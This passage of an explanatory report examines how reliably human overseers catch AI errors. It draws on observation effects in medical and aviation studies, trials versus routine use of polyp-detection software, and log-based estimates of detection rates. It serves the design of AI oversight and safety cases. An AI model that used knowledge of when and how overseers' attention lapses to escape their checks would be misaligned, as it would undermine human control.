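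Nobody knows how many of these patients had adenomas, so neither figure is the kind of detection rate a safety case needs. If half the patients in each group had one, the colonoscopists would have caught 79% of those patients when observed and 57% when not. Their miss rate would then have been about twice as high without the observer (43% against 21%).

The study did not randomise patients, and adjustment may not have removed every difference between the groups. The Montreal assistant may also have helped to find polyps. *Nurse Participation in Colonoscopy Observation versus the Colonoscopist Alone* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) pooled three randomised trials in which a nurse also watched for polyps, and the adenoma detection rate rose from 39.3% to 45.7%. If the Montreal assistant pointed anything out, part of the gain came from having a second person looking. An observer who sits beside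 an AI reviewer could have the same influence without saying much.

Observation did not significantly increase the detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind. These are rarer, so the study may have been too small to show a change. Or they may be easier to see, so that colonoscopists find most of them even without an observer. Anyone writing a safety case needs to know which explanation applies to the AI failures they are concerned with, because catching more minor errors would raise the detection rate without preventing much harm.

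Other studies of recorded procedures tried to make the observer less noticeable. For *Cecal retroflexion is infrequently performed in routine practice*, researchers at an American hospital filmed at least 28 procedures per colonoscopist over six weeks. The colonoscopists had consented and knew about the recorders, but didn't know which procedures were being filmed. This stops people from being more careful only when filmed, although it may make them slightly more careful all the time.

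*Substantial and sustained improvement of serrated polyp detection* reports a Dutch training trial in which only the trained endoscopists knew about the study, so observation could have inflated the measured benefit of training. The researchers doubt that it did, because they mentioned the monitoring only at two training sessions in five years and every Dutch endoscopist already faces penalties for a low detection rate. The second reason fits Leonard and Masatu's idea that people already under close scrutiny have less room to change their behavior when observed, but the trial did not measure the effect of observation. *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy* raises the same concern about trials of AI-assisted colonoscopy.

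### Habituation and run-in periods

*Habituation* is the weakening of a reaction as people get used to its cause. If reviewers habituate to being studied, researchers can begin a trial with a *run-in period* and discard its results.

Many reports that observation effects are short-lived concern how quickly behaviour returns to normal after the observer leaves, which would not help a trial in which the observation continues. *Out of sight, out of mind* (Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski, 2020) found that staff on two Toronto transplant wards used the dispensers in the room nearest the auditor about 2.5 times as often as usual. According to Purssell and colleagues, the overall rate was 4.08 uses an hour before an audit, 5.72 during it, 5.6 shortly afterwards and 4.06 an hour later. In Rahe's study, staff stayed above their usual level throughout the student's sessions of two and a half hours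 and returned to it as soon as she left.

There is less evidence that people get used to an observer who stays. The Tanzanian clinicians did so within about a morning of work, and Goodwin's physicians may have done so by the second day. *Impact of hawthorne effect on healthcare professionals* (Choi, Jung and Grantcharov, 2019) reviewed 23 studies. Only three had continued observation, and the effect weakened in two of them. Purssell and colleagues found no hand hygiene study that used habituation as its comparison.

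Reactions to being observed sometimes grow over time. *Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs* used hallway observers with a cover story, and limited each session to 15 minutes because earlier work had found that compliance tends to rise after about that long. Presumably staff need time to notice that someone is watching. Discarding the start of each session as a run-in would have removed the data least affected by observation. In another Tanzanian study, *Monitoring patient care through health facility exit interviews*, the effect of interviewing patients on clinicians' prescribing followed a U-shape over the study period.

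A time series can show that a reaction to being observed has faded, but showing that it has disappeared requires a measurement from before the study. Suppose reviewers catch 92% of AI failures in the first week of a trial, 85% in the third and 84% in the fourth. Their ordinary rate might be 84%, or it might be 75% and they are still making some extra effort. The decline could also come from fatigue, complacency or harder cases. Leonard and Masatu could interpret their curve only because patients had told them what care was like before the research team arrived.

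A run-in also depends on people forgetting the observer, and trials often remind them. Leonard and Masatu attribute the fading of the effect in Tanzania to researchers who sat passively, gave no feedback and had no power to reward anyone. A trial that sends reviewers weekly scores or interviews them every Friday gives them little chance to forget. Software that records in the background may be easier to ignore. De Masi and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people reported changing their behaviour less for cameras than for human observers. But *Artificial intelligence for monitoring hand hygiene compliance in healthcare settings* warns that some effect may remain whenever people know they are being monitored.

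### Effort and ability in checking AI output

The hand hygiene studies don't justify dividing a measured detection rate of 90% by Hagel's 2.8 to predict 32% in deployment. Hospital staff know how to clean their hands, it takes seconds, and an auditor can see when someone doesn't do it. But a reviewer may miss a subtle AI error even when trying hard to find it.

Leonard and Masatu's equation may be a better way to think about the difference. Suppose reviewers can catch an error only by opening the source document and then recognising what is wrong. In this example, with invented figures, observation raises the share of documents they open from 60% to 90% but does not make them better at recognising errors.

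| Type of error | Recognised once the document is open | Caught in ordinary work | Caught when observed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong quotation | 95% | 57% | 86% | 29 points |
| Misread table | 70% | 42% | 63% | 21 points |
| Flaw in a statistical argument | 20% | 12% | 18% | 6 points |

The ratio is 1.5 throughout, but the gain in percentage points is largest for errors that are obvious to anyone who looks. Errors that reviewers can see without opening anything would show no gain. A trial's observation effect would therefore depend on which failures the AI produced.

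Several findings suggest that observation changes effort more than ability. The 2014 review reported that obstetricians estimated babies' weights no better when they knew about a study. Almog's freelancers spent longer on their first answers when watched, but the answers did not improve. Goodwin's physicians also spent longer on visits. Rahe and colleagues found that staff cleaned their hands more often when observed but took about the same amount of sanitiser each time, which they attribute to habit.

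Observation can affect even skilled work. Colonoscopy takes years to learn, yet the observed doctors in Montreal found more, perhaps because they looked harder. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why the ‘Hawthone effect’ matters when covering medical studies* describes a study of American hospitals in which fewer patients died during weeks of unannounced inspections, especially at major teaching hospitals. Staff are very unlikely to have become more skilled just for those weeks. Attention is partly effort and partly ability, since reviewers can decide to concentrate but may not be able to keep it up for a whole shift.

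Extra care can also be unhelpful. De Masi and colleagues worry that clinicians on camera will avoid appropriate but unconventional decisions, or favour actions that look good in the record. The judges who followed an algorithm more closely before elections may have had a similar motive.

Researchers can partly separate effort from ability with software logs, which show how long reviewers spend on each case and which documents they open. If observed reviewers open more documents but recognise the same share of the errors in them, effort probably accounts for the difference in performance. The comparison is imperfect because reviewers may normally skip the additional documents for good reason, and errors in those documents may be easier or harder to recognise than errors in the others.

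## The same AI tools in trials and in routine use

Another way to look for observation effects is to check whether people using an AI tool do as well in routine use as in trials. If they do worse, observation is one of several possible causes. The most thoroughly studied tool is software that looks for polyps during colonoscopy. In Montreal, doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found more adenomas when they were observed.

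### What the colonoscopy trials found

The software analyses the live video from the colonoscope and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp. Some systems also sound an alarm. The doctor decides whether the box marks a real polyp and whether to remove it, and a pathologist examines the tissue. The doctor can therefore reject the AI's output, as an overseer would, but also searches for polyps alongside it, and the trials measure what the two find together.

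Their usual outcome is again the adenoma detection rate, which is a coarse measure. Once the doctor has found one adenoma in a patient, any others the software detects don't change the rate.

*AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* summarises a 2024 meta-analysis in which Soleymanjahi and colleagues pooled 44 randomised trials. The software raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. In the trials where patients had two colonoscopies in a row, it reduced the share of adenomas that doctors missed the first time from 35.3% to 16.1%.

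The benefit varies by product. In the 2026 review *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, the risk ratio ranged from 1.02 to 1.36 across systems in randomised trials, and the gain was not statistically significant for two of them. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* combined 48 trials and estimated a risk ratio of 1.15 (95% interval 1.08 to 1.22) for GI Genius. Several hospitals have also studied this device in routine use.

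In the trials covered by the 2026 review, doctors knew when they had the tool. The review does not estimate the size of any Hawthorne effect, but it cautions against judging doctors' baseline skill from their detection rates in a trial, since observation may already have changed those rates.

### The Stanford trial

Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues (2023), in *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance*, tested what happens when a hospital simply makes the tool available. They installed GI Genius in Stanford's largest outpatient endoscopy unit for three months in 2022 and used five other units as controls. The doctors received basic training but were not told the hypotheses. Small signs on the monitors reminded them to consider switching the device on.

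The doctors used the tool in 97% of eligible procedures. The main analysis covered 619 screening and surveillance colonoscopies by 24 unselected doctors. They found adenomas in 40.1% of patients, compared with 41.8% in 619 earlier procedures.

Ladabaum and colleagues write that this contrasts sharply with the randomised trials, but their data are compatible with both no benefit and the full benefit seen in trials of the same device. That full benefit, a risk ratio of 1.15, would have raised Stanford's rate by about six points. The simple before-and-after comparison appears to rule this out, since its 95% interval runs from roughly −7 to +4 points. However, their main analysis also allows for changes at the control units, and it gives an odds ratio of 1.14 (0.83 to 1.56). From Stanford's starting rate, a risk ratio of 1.15 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.29, which is well inside that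 interval.

Nor were the doctors unwatched. Stanford routinely audits their detection rates, and technicians recorded whether they used the tool.

### What the Stanford doctors believed

In *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial*, Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues (2024) surveyed the doctors only after the trial ended, because the questions might have changed how the doctors worked. Twenty-two of the 24 replied. More than 80% recalled being enthusiastic about AI in endoscopy before they tried the tool. Before they learned the results, 43% thought it had improved their overall performance, but only two thought it had found a clinically meaningful number of polyps that they had missed.

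Watkins and colleagues then disclosed the results and surveyed the doctors again. Most (62%) were surprised, and the same share agreed that the tool may not have found many polyps they would otherwise have missed. Fewer (29%) agreed that it may have led doctors to try less hard to expose the bowel lining, an explanation more popular among those with high detection rates. Others mentioned frequent false alarms, the short trial and Stanford's already high standards. Interviews with 11 doctors produced no single explanation.

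Given the survey responses, distrust of AI is an unlikely cause of the result. Many doctors sensed an improvement that did not appear in the data, which is a reason for researchers to measure performance directly.

### Trials without a gain and routine use with one

If observation produced the benefit, trials should usually find one and routine studies should usually not. The evidence is more mixed.

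Maas, Rath and colleagues (*A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, 2024) randomised patients at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada and found almost identical detection rates with and without the tool. Lux, Saßmannshausen and colleagues (*Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, 2026) found no significant benefit among ten experienced German doctors. Sekiguchi, Chang and colleagues (*Efficacy of Computer‐Aided Detection System on Adenomatous and Serrated Lesion Detection*) ran a trial across the Asia-Pacific region and also found that the rates with and without the tool were within one percentage point of each other, at about 54%.

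The largest study of routine use did find a gain. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American hospitals for military veterans, where randomly selected facilities received the GI Genius device. The researchers took the outcomes from existing databases. Adenoma detection rose by 4.2 percentage points at the 42 facilities with the device and fell by 0.7 points at the 97 without it.

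In *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice* (2025), Ham, Lee and colleagues found an even larger gain at a Korean hospital that had AI in two of its four endoscopy rooms. A nurse assigned patients to rooms in the usual way. But the doctors knew that researchers were monitoring their performance, so the study measured observed practice, even though its title calls the practice routine.

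The Korean result also partly reflects which doctors did the procedures. The researchers matched patients on age, sex and other characteristics, but not on their doctor. Doctors with high detection rates performed 53% of the AI procedures and 39% of the others. Before matching, the gap between the groups was 7.7 points, and giving both groups the same mix of doctors reduces it to about 5.5.

*A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection* found a gain among three doctors at a rural American medical centre, but had no control group. MDedge's *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Falls Short in Real-World Practice* describes a meta-analysis of eight non-randomised studies by Patel and colleagues.

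| Setting | Design | Rate without AI | Rate with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 trials, pooled | Randomised patients | 36.7% | 44.7% |
| Seven hospitals | Randomised patients | 37.7% | 38.4% |
| German private practices | Randomised patients | 32.9% | 34.5% |
| Stanford | Before and after, with control units | 41.8% | 40.1% |
| Veterans' hospitals | Before and after, randomised facilities | 50.7% | 54.9% |
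| Korean hospital | Rooms with and without AI | 26.4% | 35.9% |
| Rural medical centre | Before and after | 30.1% | 35.8% |
| Eight non-randomised studies, pooled | Mixed | 38% | 44% |

Patel and colleagues conclude that the tool did not improve detection in practice. Their risk ratio was 1.11, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.28, which includes the 1.21 that Soleymanjahi and colleagues found in trials. A third of their studies favoured colonoscopy without the tool, which is better evidence that results in practice differ from those in trials. Another meta-analysis of routine studies, cited by Ham and colleagues, found a gain of only half a point.

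### How much of the gap observation explains

Observation inflates the difference between a trial's arms only if doctors put in more effort with the tool on than with it off, which is possible because they can see whether it is on. Ladabaum and colleagues point out that doctors in the randomised trials knew the hypotheses and must have realised that they could influence the results for a new technology. These doctors may have exposed the bowel lining more thoroughly with the tool on, which would help the software because it can only mark polyps that the camera shows.

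Observation could also prevent complacency. A doctor who trusts the software may search less carefully, but only when it is on. If being watched prevents this, the tool will look better in the trial than in routine use, even if nobody deliberately favours the AI arm.

A blinded trial is the best test of whether favouritism explains the gain. *Effect of a deep-learning computer-aided detection system on adenoma detection during colonoscopy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) randomised 962 patients to colonoscopy with the real software or a sham program. According to Healio's *Computer-aided colonoscopy improves adenoma detection* (2020), only a separate observer saw the alerts, on a second monitor, and reported them to the doctor. Doctors found adenomas in 34% of patients with the real software and 28% with the sham, so favouritism is unlikely to account for the whole gain. Some doctors may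 still have guessed from the quality of the alerts which program they had.

The blinded trial doesn't test the complacency explanation. Doctors in both arms thought they might have working software, so they all had the same reason to relax. The alerts could therefore make a real difference in the trial that later disappears in practice, if doctors with the tool search less carefully than they did without it.

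Inspection times are weaker evidence. If doctors tried harder with the tool, they should have taken longer to withdraw the colonoscope, which is when they search for polyps. In the 2026 review, withdrawal took between 0.12 and 0.81 minutes longer with AI, depending on the system, but doctors may have spent some of this time checking alerts. Lux and colleagues found no increase, but they cite an earlier study in which doctors searched longer and found more adenomas when they knew someone was timing them.

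Maas and colleagues recommended a maximum withdrawal time of ten minutes partly to limit this kind of reaction. They suggest that running the trial for nearly two years also reduced the Hawthorne effect, and that this may help explain why they found no gain. But they did not measure whether the effect declined. The interval for the difference between their arms runs from −7.8 to 9.3 points, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit as large as the pooled eight points.

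A trial's control arm can show whether taking part raised performance in general. For *Automatic Quality Control System and Adenoma Detection Rates During Routine Colonoscopy* (2025), Liu, Zhou and colleagues recruited 15 Chinese doctors with low or moderate detection rates. The average rate at the doctors' six hospitals was 24% over the previous year, and the rate in the control arm was 22.6%, so there is no sign that observation helped. The comparison is rough, because the 24% may include other doctors at those hospitals.

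With AI, the Chinese doctors reached 32.7%. Besides marking polyps, their system timed the withdrawal and prompted them to slow down or clean the bowel. Liu and colleagues also required them to check every alert carefully. Such a rule can inflate the difference between arms without any observation effect, because it applies only to the AI arm and may lapse after the trial. The same would happen in an oversight trial if the protocol made reviewers open every item an AI tool flagged, but their employer later let them choose which ones to open.

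GI Genius raised detection at the veterans' hospitals by about 10% in relative terms, after allowing for the small fall at control facilities, compared with 15% in the randomised trials. Roughly a third of the benefit seems to have disappeared, although the trials' interval of 8% to 22% includes 10%.

Observation is only one possible explanation for that missing third. Another is that the study measured the effect of having the device available, and doctors did not always switch it on. In a survey described in GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, about three-quarters said they used it in more than 80% of screening and surveillance procedures. Observation therefore probably accounts for a few percentage points of the detection rate at most, and possibly none.

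### Other explanations for the gap

Watkins and colleagues note that experienced doctors who also wrote the papers often performed the colonoscopies in randomised trials. These doctors may both hope the tool succeeds and use it more skilfully. The Stanford result suggests that enthusiasm alone is not enough, but a researcher who has studied the software may know better which alerts to take seriously. Ordinary users often find the alerts a nuisance. In a disappointing American study discussed by Rex in *Another real-world U.S. trial of computer-aided detection fails to impress*, 82% complained of too many false positives and 58% found the tool distracting. Over half of the Stanford doctors turned off the tool's sound.

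Baseline skill is a less convincing explanation. Doctors who already find most adenomas have little to gain, and *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found a significant increase only in an exploratory subgroup. But at Stanford even the doctors with the lowest detection rates did not improve, while at the veterans' hospitals all five skill groups did. Dominitz told GI & Hepatology News that this was a surprise and that even doctors with rates above 65% had improved.

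A detection rate can also be high because more of the patients have adenomas. If 60% of a hospital's patients have adenomas and its doctors find them in 50% of all patients, the tool could raise the detection rate by up to ten percentage points. At a hospital where 45% have adenomas and doctors find them in 40%, it could add at most five, even though the detection rate there is lower to begin with. Randomisation balances the patients between a trial's arms, but it does not make them resemble patients elsewhere. Lux and colleagues note that fewer than 40% of patients in two earlier European trials came for screening, compared with over 90% in theirs.

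Publication bias may also have exaggerated the trial results. Lux and colleagues planned their trial to detect a gain of nine points because the four earlier trials they relied on had found gains of 8.8 to 15.2. Based on their own data, a new trial would need more than 6,000 patients in each arm. If researchers did not publish small, disappointing trials, the pooled gain is too large for reasons unrelated to how doctors behaved. Lux and colleagues also report that Soleymanjahi's team rated the certainty of the trial evidence as very low, partly because of publication bias.

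Although some trials done close to ordinary practice have had disappointing results, MDedge's *AI-Aided Colonoscopy’s ‘Intelligent’ Module Ups Polyp Detection* reports that the British COLO-DETECT trial found more premalignant polyps with GI Genius in routine colonoscopy.

All these comparisons measure how much a tool changes detection. They provide little evidence about whether observation raises detection rates overall, because patients in trials and routine practice differ too much to compare their detection rates directly.

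### Mammography in the laboratory and the clinic

Radiologists had a similar experience with earlier software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. For *Screening Mammography with Computer-aided Detection* (2001), Freer and Ulissey studied 12,860 mammograms that radiologists read first without the marks and then with them. The second reading increased the number of cancers detected by 19.5%. But the radiologists knew a second reading would follow, so they may have been less careful than usual in the first, which would exaggerate the software's benefit.

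Results in practice were much weaker. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) covered 43 American facilities, seven of which adopted the software. At those seven, the share of cancers detected rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, which could be due to chance. The share of healthy women correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies increased by about a fifth. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) found that radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it. Radiologists who worked both with and without the software detected fewer cancers when they used it.

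A study of radiologists working without AI suggests that test conditions can also make people look worse. In *The "Laboratory" Effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) asked nine experienced radiologists to read mammograms in a laboratory, including some they had previously read in the clinic. On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic and differed less from one another there.

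This rare comparison of performance levels used the same professionals and the same images. It does not isolate the effect of observation, because the laboratory readings had no consequences for patients and the set contained far more cancers than ordinary screening. Still, anyone who plans to adjust a measured detection rate downward because participants knew about the study should first check whether other features of the test had already lowered it. Overseers may do worse in a trial than at work if they think a missed error will cause no real harm.

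Newer AI has done better in both trials and routine use. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomised more than 100,000 women, AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and standard screening detected 5.0 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial*). A study of 463,094 women in Germany's ordinary screening programme found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

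The relative gain was about 28% in the Swedish trial and 18% in German practice. Observation might explain some of this gap, but the two programmes used different software and gave it different roles. German radiologists also chose when to use the AI, and the researchers could only partly adjust for that choice.

### Who agrees to take part

Two trials of software developers by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, show how recruitment can distort results. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues randomly allowed or forbade AI for each of 246 tasks that 16 developers did on their own projects. The developers recorded their screens.

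Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, although afterwards they estimated that it had made them 20% faster. Like the Stanford doctors, they misjudged how much the tool helped. The recordings covered tasks with and without AI, so if being recorded made the developers work harder in general, that effect should largely cancel out in the comparison. A wish to show the researchers how well they use AI would not cancel out, because it would affect only the tasks where AI was allowed. The trial had no unrecorded group, so it cannot show whether either effect occurred. It also tested tools much weaker than those available now.

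METR began a second trial later in 2025 and described its problems in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR estimated that AI cut task time by 18% among developers from the first trial and 4% among new recruits, but neither result was statistically significant. METR thinks the real savings were probably larger, because the missing developers and tasks were likely those AI would have helped most.

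An oversight trial that makes some reviewers work without AI could lose the same kind of people. Those who depend on AI most may check it least, so their absence would raise the measured detection rate. Suppose half of a company's reviewers volunteer and catch 90% of the AI's failures, while the others would catch 70%. If both halves handle the same number of failures, the company's real rate is 80%, even if being studied changes nobody's behaviour. Randomising the volunteers between two tools would not correct this, because the less careful half would be missing from both arms.

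Including everyone who does the job avoids the problem. The veterans' study came close by giving the device to whole facilities and using their existing records, although individual doctors could leave it off.

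## Records of ordinary use and the limits set by consent

The researchers who studied the veterans' hospitals took their outcomes from databases the hospitals already kept, so the measurements gave doctors nothing new to react to. Companies that use AI keep similar records. If those records showed how often overseers catch the AI's failures, a safety case could use them instead of a trial.

### From worn floor tiles to system logs

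Social scientists have long collected evidence that people leave behind without being asked. In their 1966 book *Unobtrusive Measures*, Eugene Webb and colleagues describe a Chicago museum where staff had to replace the floor tiles around an exhibit of hatching chicks every six weeks or so, while tiles elsewhere lasted for years. The wear showed that the exhibit was popular, and measuring it did not change where visitors walked. Webb and colleagues also used archives, such as sales and library records. They warned that such evidence has biases of its own, because some events leave more traces than others and some traces last longer.

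Software that sends AI outputs to human reviewers leaves traces too.

| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Someone accepted the output | Whether they read it |
| Override | Someone rejected or replaced the output | Whether it was wrong |
| Time spent | How long the case was open | Whether the reviewer was reading or at lunch |
| Edit | What the reviewer changed | Whether the change fixed an error or suited the reviewer's taste |
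| Later reversal | Someone undid an approved decision | How many errors nobody has found |

An approval shows that someone clicked a button, but they may not have read what they approved. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak write that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated requests for permission. They are describing a feature of Cursor, a coding tool, and give this as a reason not to ask users about every action. Timing can reveal the worst cases, such as a 600-word letter approved in three seconds, but a reviewer who keeps the letter open for three minutes may not have read it either.

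Override rates are just as hard to interpret. Let *w* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of correct outputs that reviewers reject. Then

override rate = *w* × *d* + (1 − *w*) × *f*

The log supplies only the left-hand side. In the invented example below, three companies have the same override rate of 5%.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Company A | Company B | Company C |
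|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong outputs approved | 10 | 160 | 10 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 20% | 50% |

A falling override rate is equally ambiguous, because the AI may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking.

A company can fill the gap by having experts recheck a random sample of approved outputs. The experts will know that they are part of an audit, but this cannot affect decisions the reviewers have already made. A small sample, however, gives an imprecise detection rate. Suppose company A rechecks all 50 overrides and 190 of its 950 approvals, and finds two errors among the approvals. Its best estimate is ten missed errors and a detection rate of 80%. But the sample is compatible with as few as two missed errors, the ones already found, or as many as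 about 36, so the detection rate could be anywhere from 53% to 95%. The experts have to recheck more approvals when failures are rarer.

### Logs of people supervising AI agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses logs of millions of interactions to study how people supervise agents, AI systems that take actions such as running code. Some of the logs come from the service through which other companies connect to Anthropic's models. These logs cover thousands of customers, but Anthropic cannot reliably link separate requests into sessions, so it could study only single actions. The rest come from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. Anthropic can follow these sessions from start to finish, but they cover only one product.

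Claude Code asks users to approve each action unless they change the settings. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let it work without these approvals in about 20% of sessions. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the study, reports over 40% for people who have used it at least 750 times. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

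Experienced users may therefore be replacing step-by-step approval with watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong. Whether they catch more failures depends on how often the agent fails. They could have caught at most 90% of failures if the agent went wrong in 10% of their turns, and at most 30% if it went wrong in 30%. They may also give the agent harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions even if they watched no more closely.

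Even the rise in automatic approval has several possible explanations. Anthropic notes that some people may be adjusting the product to their preferences as they get to know it. People who dislike working with an agent may also stop using it long before their 750th session, which would leave a more trusting group.

More data of the same kind would not settle this. Anthropic has since analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. A sample that large gives a very precise interruption rate, but it does not show the mistakes that users let through. Another AI model could reread the sessions to look for those mistakes, but the estimate would then depend on how many it misses.

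### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Occasionally an accident supplies the missing information. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Screeners decide which reports to "screen in" for investigation by a social worker. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to score each report's risk from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's predicted risk of removal from home was 18 or more, the tool marked the report as a mandatory screen-in, which a screener could close only with a supervisor's approval.

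The county later discovered that the tool had calculated some scores from wrong inputs, mainly because database queries returned zeros instead of a family's records. Most scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the screeners had seen and done up to December 2017.

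This fault made it possible to measure oversight without setting up a study. De-Arteaga and colleagues had the wrong scores the AI showed, the scores it should have shown and a record of each decision. Nobody knew about the errors yet, so the expectation that someone would count them could not have made screeners try harder. They were working under the county's usual supervision, as is normal in deployment.

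| Reports | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| Marked mandatory, all | 66% |
| Marked mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Shown score of 11–15, too low | almost 60% |
| Shown score of 11–15, correct or too high | about 30% |

Screeners were particularly good at resisting scores that were too low. Among reports that should have been mandatory, they screened in about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. Later investigations supported their judgement. Among screened-in reports with a displayed score of 11–15, social workers accepted for services more than half of the families whose scores were understated, compared with 15% of the others.

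They were worse at resisting scores that were too high. The highest band was the only one in which they clearly screened in fewer overstated reports than correctly scored ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a similar accident in Maryland, where people miscalculated recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh but were more likely to go along with ones that were too lenient for violent offences. Overseers may therefore catch errors in one direction much better than in the other, and a single detection rate would hide this.

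Screeners rejected 43% of the mistaken mandatory labels and 34% of mandatory labels overall. They would probably have made many of the same rejections even if the labels had been right, so the 43% probably overstates how often they detected a mistake. Screeners had other reasons to close a report, such as a recent investigation of the same family.

The screeners also seem to have corrected for the fault without noticing it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that they might have discovered it if the tool had displayed its inputs. A screener who listens to the call, reads the family's records and forms an independent view can reach the right decision without noticing that the score is wrong. In the test with teaching videos, by contrast, experts noticed errors but rarely changed their ratings.

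This was possible because the fault affected only the score. Screeners could still see the correct records, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt whether people hired later would do as well. The fault was also not random. Zeros hid a family's history, so many of the reports with understated scores probably concerned families whose history was easy to see elsewhere. The results provide little evidence about errors that mislead the AI and the overseer in the same way.

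The comparison also treats the recalculated score as correct. A score calculated exactly as designed can still be wrong about a child's risk, and the study does not measure how often screeners catch such errors. It also cannot show what screeners would have done without the tool, because nobody could recreate the faulty scores for earlier calls.

### Flight recorders and cockpit observers

To learn how crews behave on ordinary flights, airlines combine automatic recording with observation designed to make crews comfortable.

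Flight data recording resembles a software log. Analysts search the data for moments when an aircraft went outside set limits, for example by descending too fast. *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2002), a manual from the United Nations' aviation agency, ICAO, notes that these data show where and how often this happens but not what the crew did to cause it.

In a Line Operations Safety Audit, a trained observer sits in the cockpit's spare seat on scheduled flights and records the problems the crew meet, the errors they make and how they deal with both. The method grew out of a 1994 project in which Delta Air Lines asked University of Texas researchers whether pilots used their teamwork training on real flights. *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, 2003) reports that the developers' main worry was that pilots would "fake good performance" for the observer.

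The safeguards they developed remove most reasons to do so. Observers record no names, dates or flight numbers, and most of them are ordinary pilots from the same airline. Managers and the pilots' association sign an agreement that nobody will use the results for discipline. Crews can refuse an observer without giving a reason, and if many refuse, the airline should suspend the audit because pilots evidently do not trust it. Klinect and colleagues knew of no pilot whom an airline had disciplined over anything seen in more than 2,200 audited flights. FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006), guidance from the American aviation regulator, advises airlines to wait at least a year after a major accident before an audit, because pilots would be too sensitive to observation until then.

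Crews reportedly behave quite differently on a line check, a flight on which an examiner assesses them. The FAA says that pilots' shortcuts and workarounds rarely appear there, because crews usually fly "by the book", whereas an audit can record them. ICAO makes a similar point about training, where crews can concentrate on safety because they have no schedule to keep. After audits at more than ten airlines in the early 1990s, it was clear that crews' teamwork differed a good deal from what training departments had seen. The company that runs many of the audits excludes proficiency checks from them because of the risk of "angel performance", as it explains in LOSA Collaborative's *What makes LOSA different from other observational methods?*

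| Aviation method | Closest equivalent for AI oversight | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Flight data recording | Software logs | Omits what people saw and thought |
| Voluntary reports by crews | Reviewers' reports of near misses | Omits errors that people overlook or regard as normal |
| Line Operations Safety Audit | A colleague who watches in confidence | People still know that someone is watching |
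| Line check | A formal test of reviewers | People perform for the examiner |

None of these accounts gives error rates for the same crews in an audit and on a line check, so they cannot show how large the difference is. They also come from organisations that developed, sell or promote the audits. The claim is plausible because it fits the evidence that people adjust to what they think an observer will reward, but crews are still being observed during an audit.

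Airlines could measure the remaining observation effect by comparing flight data from flights with and without an auditor, much as hospitals compared dispenser counts. The anonymity that puts pilots at ease makes this difficult, because analysts need the date and flight number to match an audit to a recording. A trusted outside body could keep the record of which audit matches which recording. A company whose reviewers agree to let colleagues watch them could use the same arrangement with software logs.

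Audits are more reliable when they measure change. Continental Airlines found 70% fewer approaches outside its stability criteria in its 2000 audit than in its 1996 audit. Observers were present both times, so a constant observation effect would largely cancel out. Klinect and colleagues expect pilots to behave more naturally in later audits if the airline has shared the earlier results with them. If that happened at Continental, observers would have seen more of the pilots' ordinary errors in the second audit, and the true improvement would be larger than the measured one.

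### Consent under the AI Act

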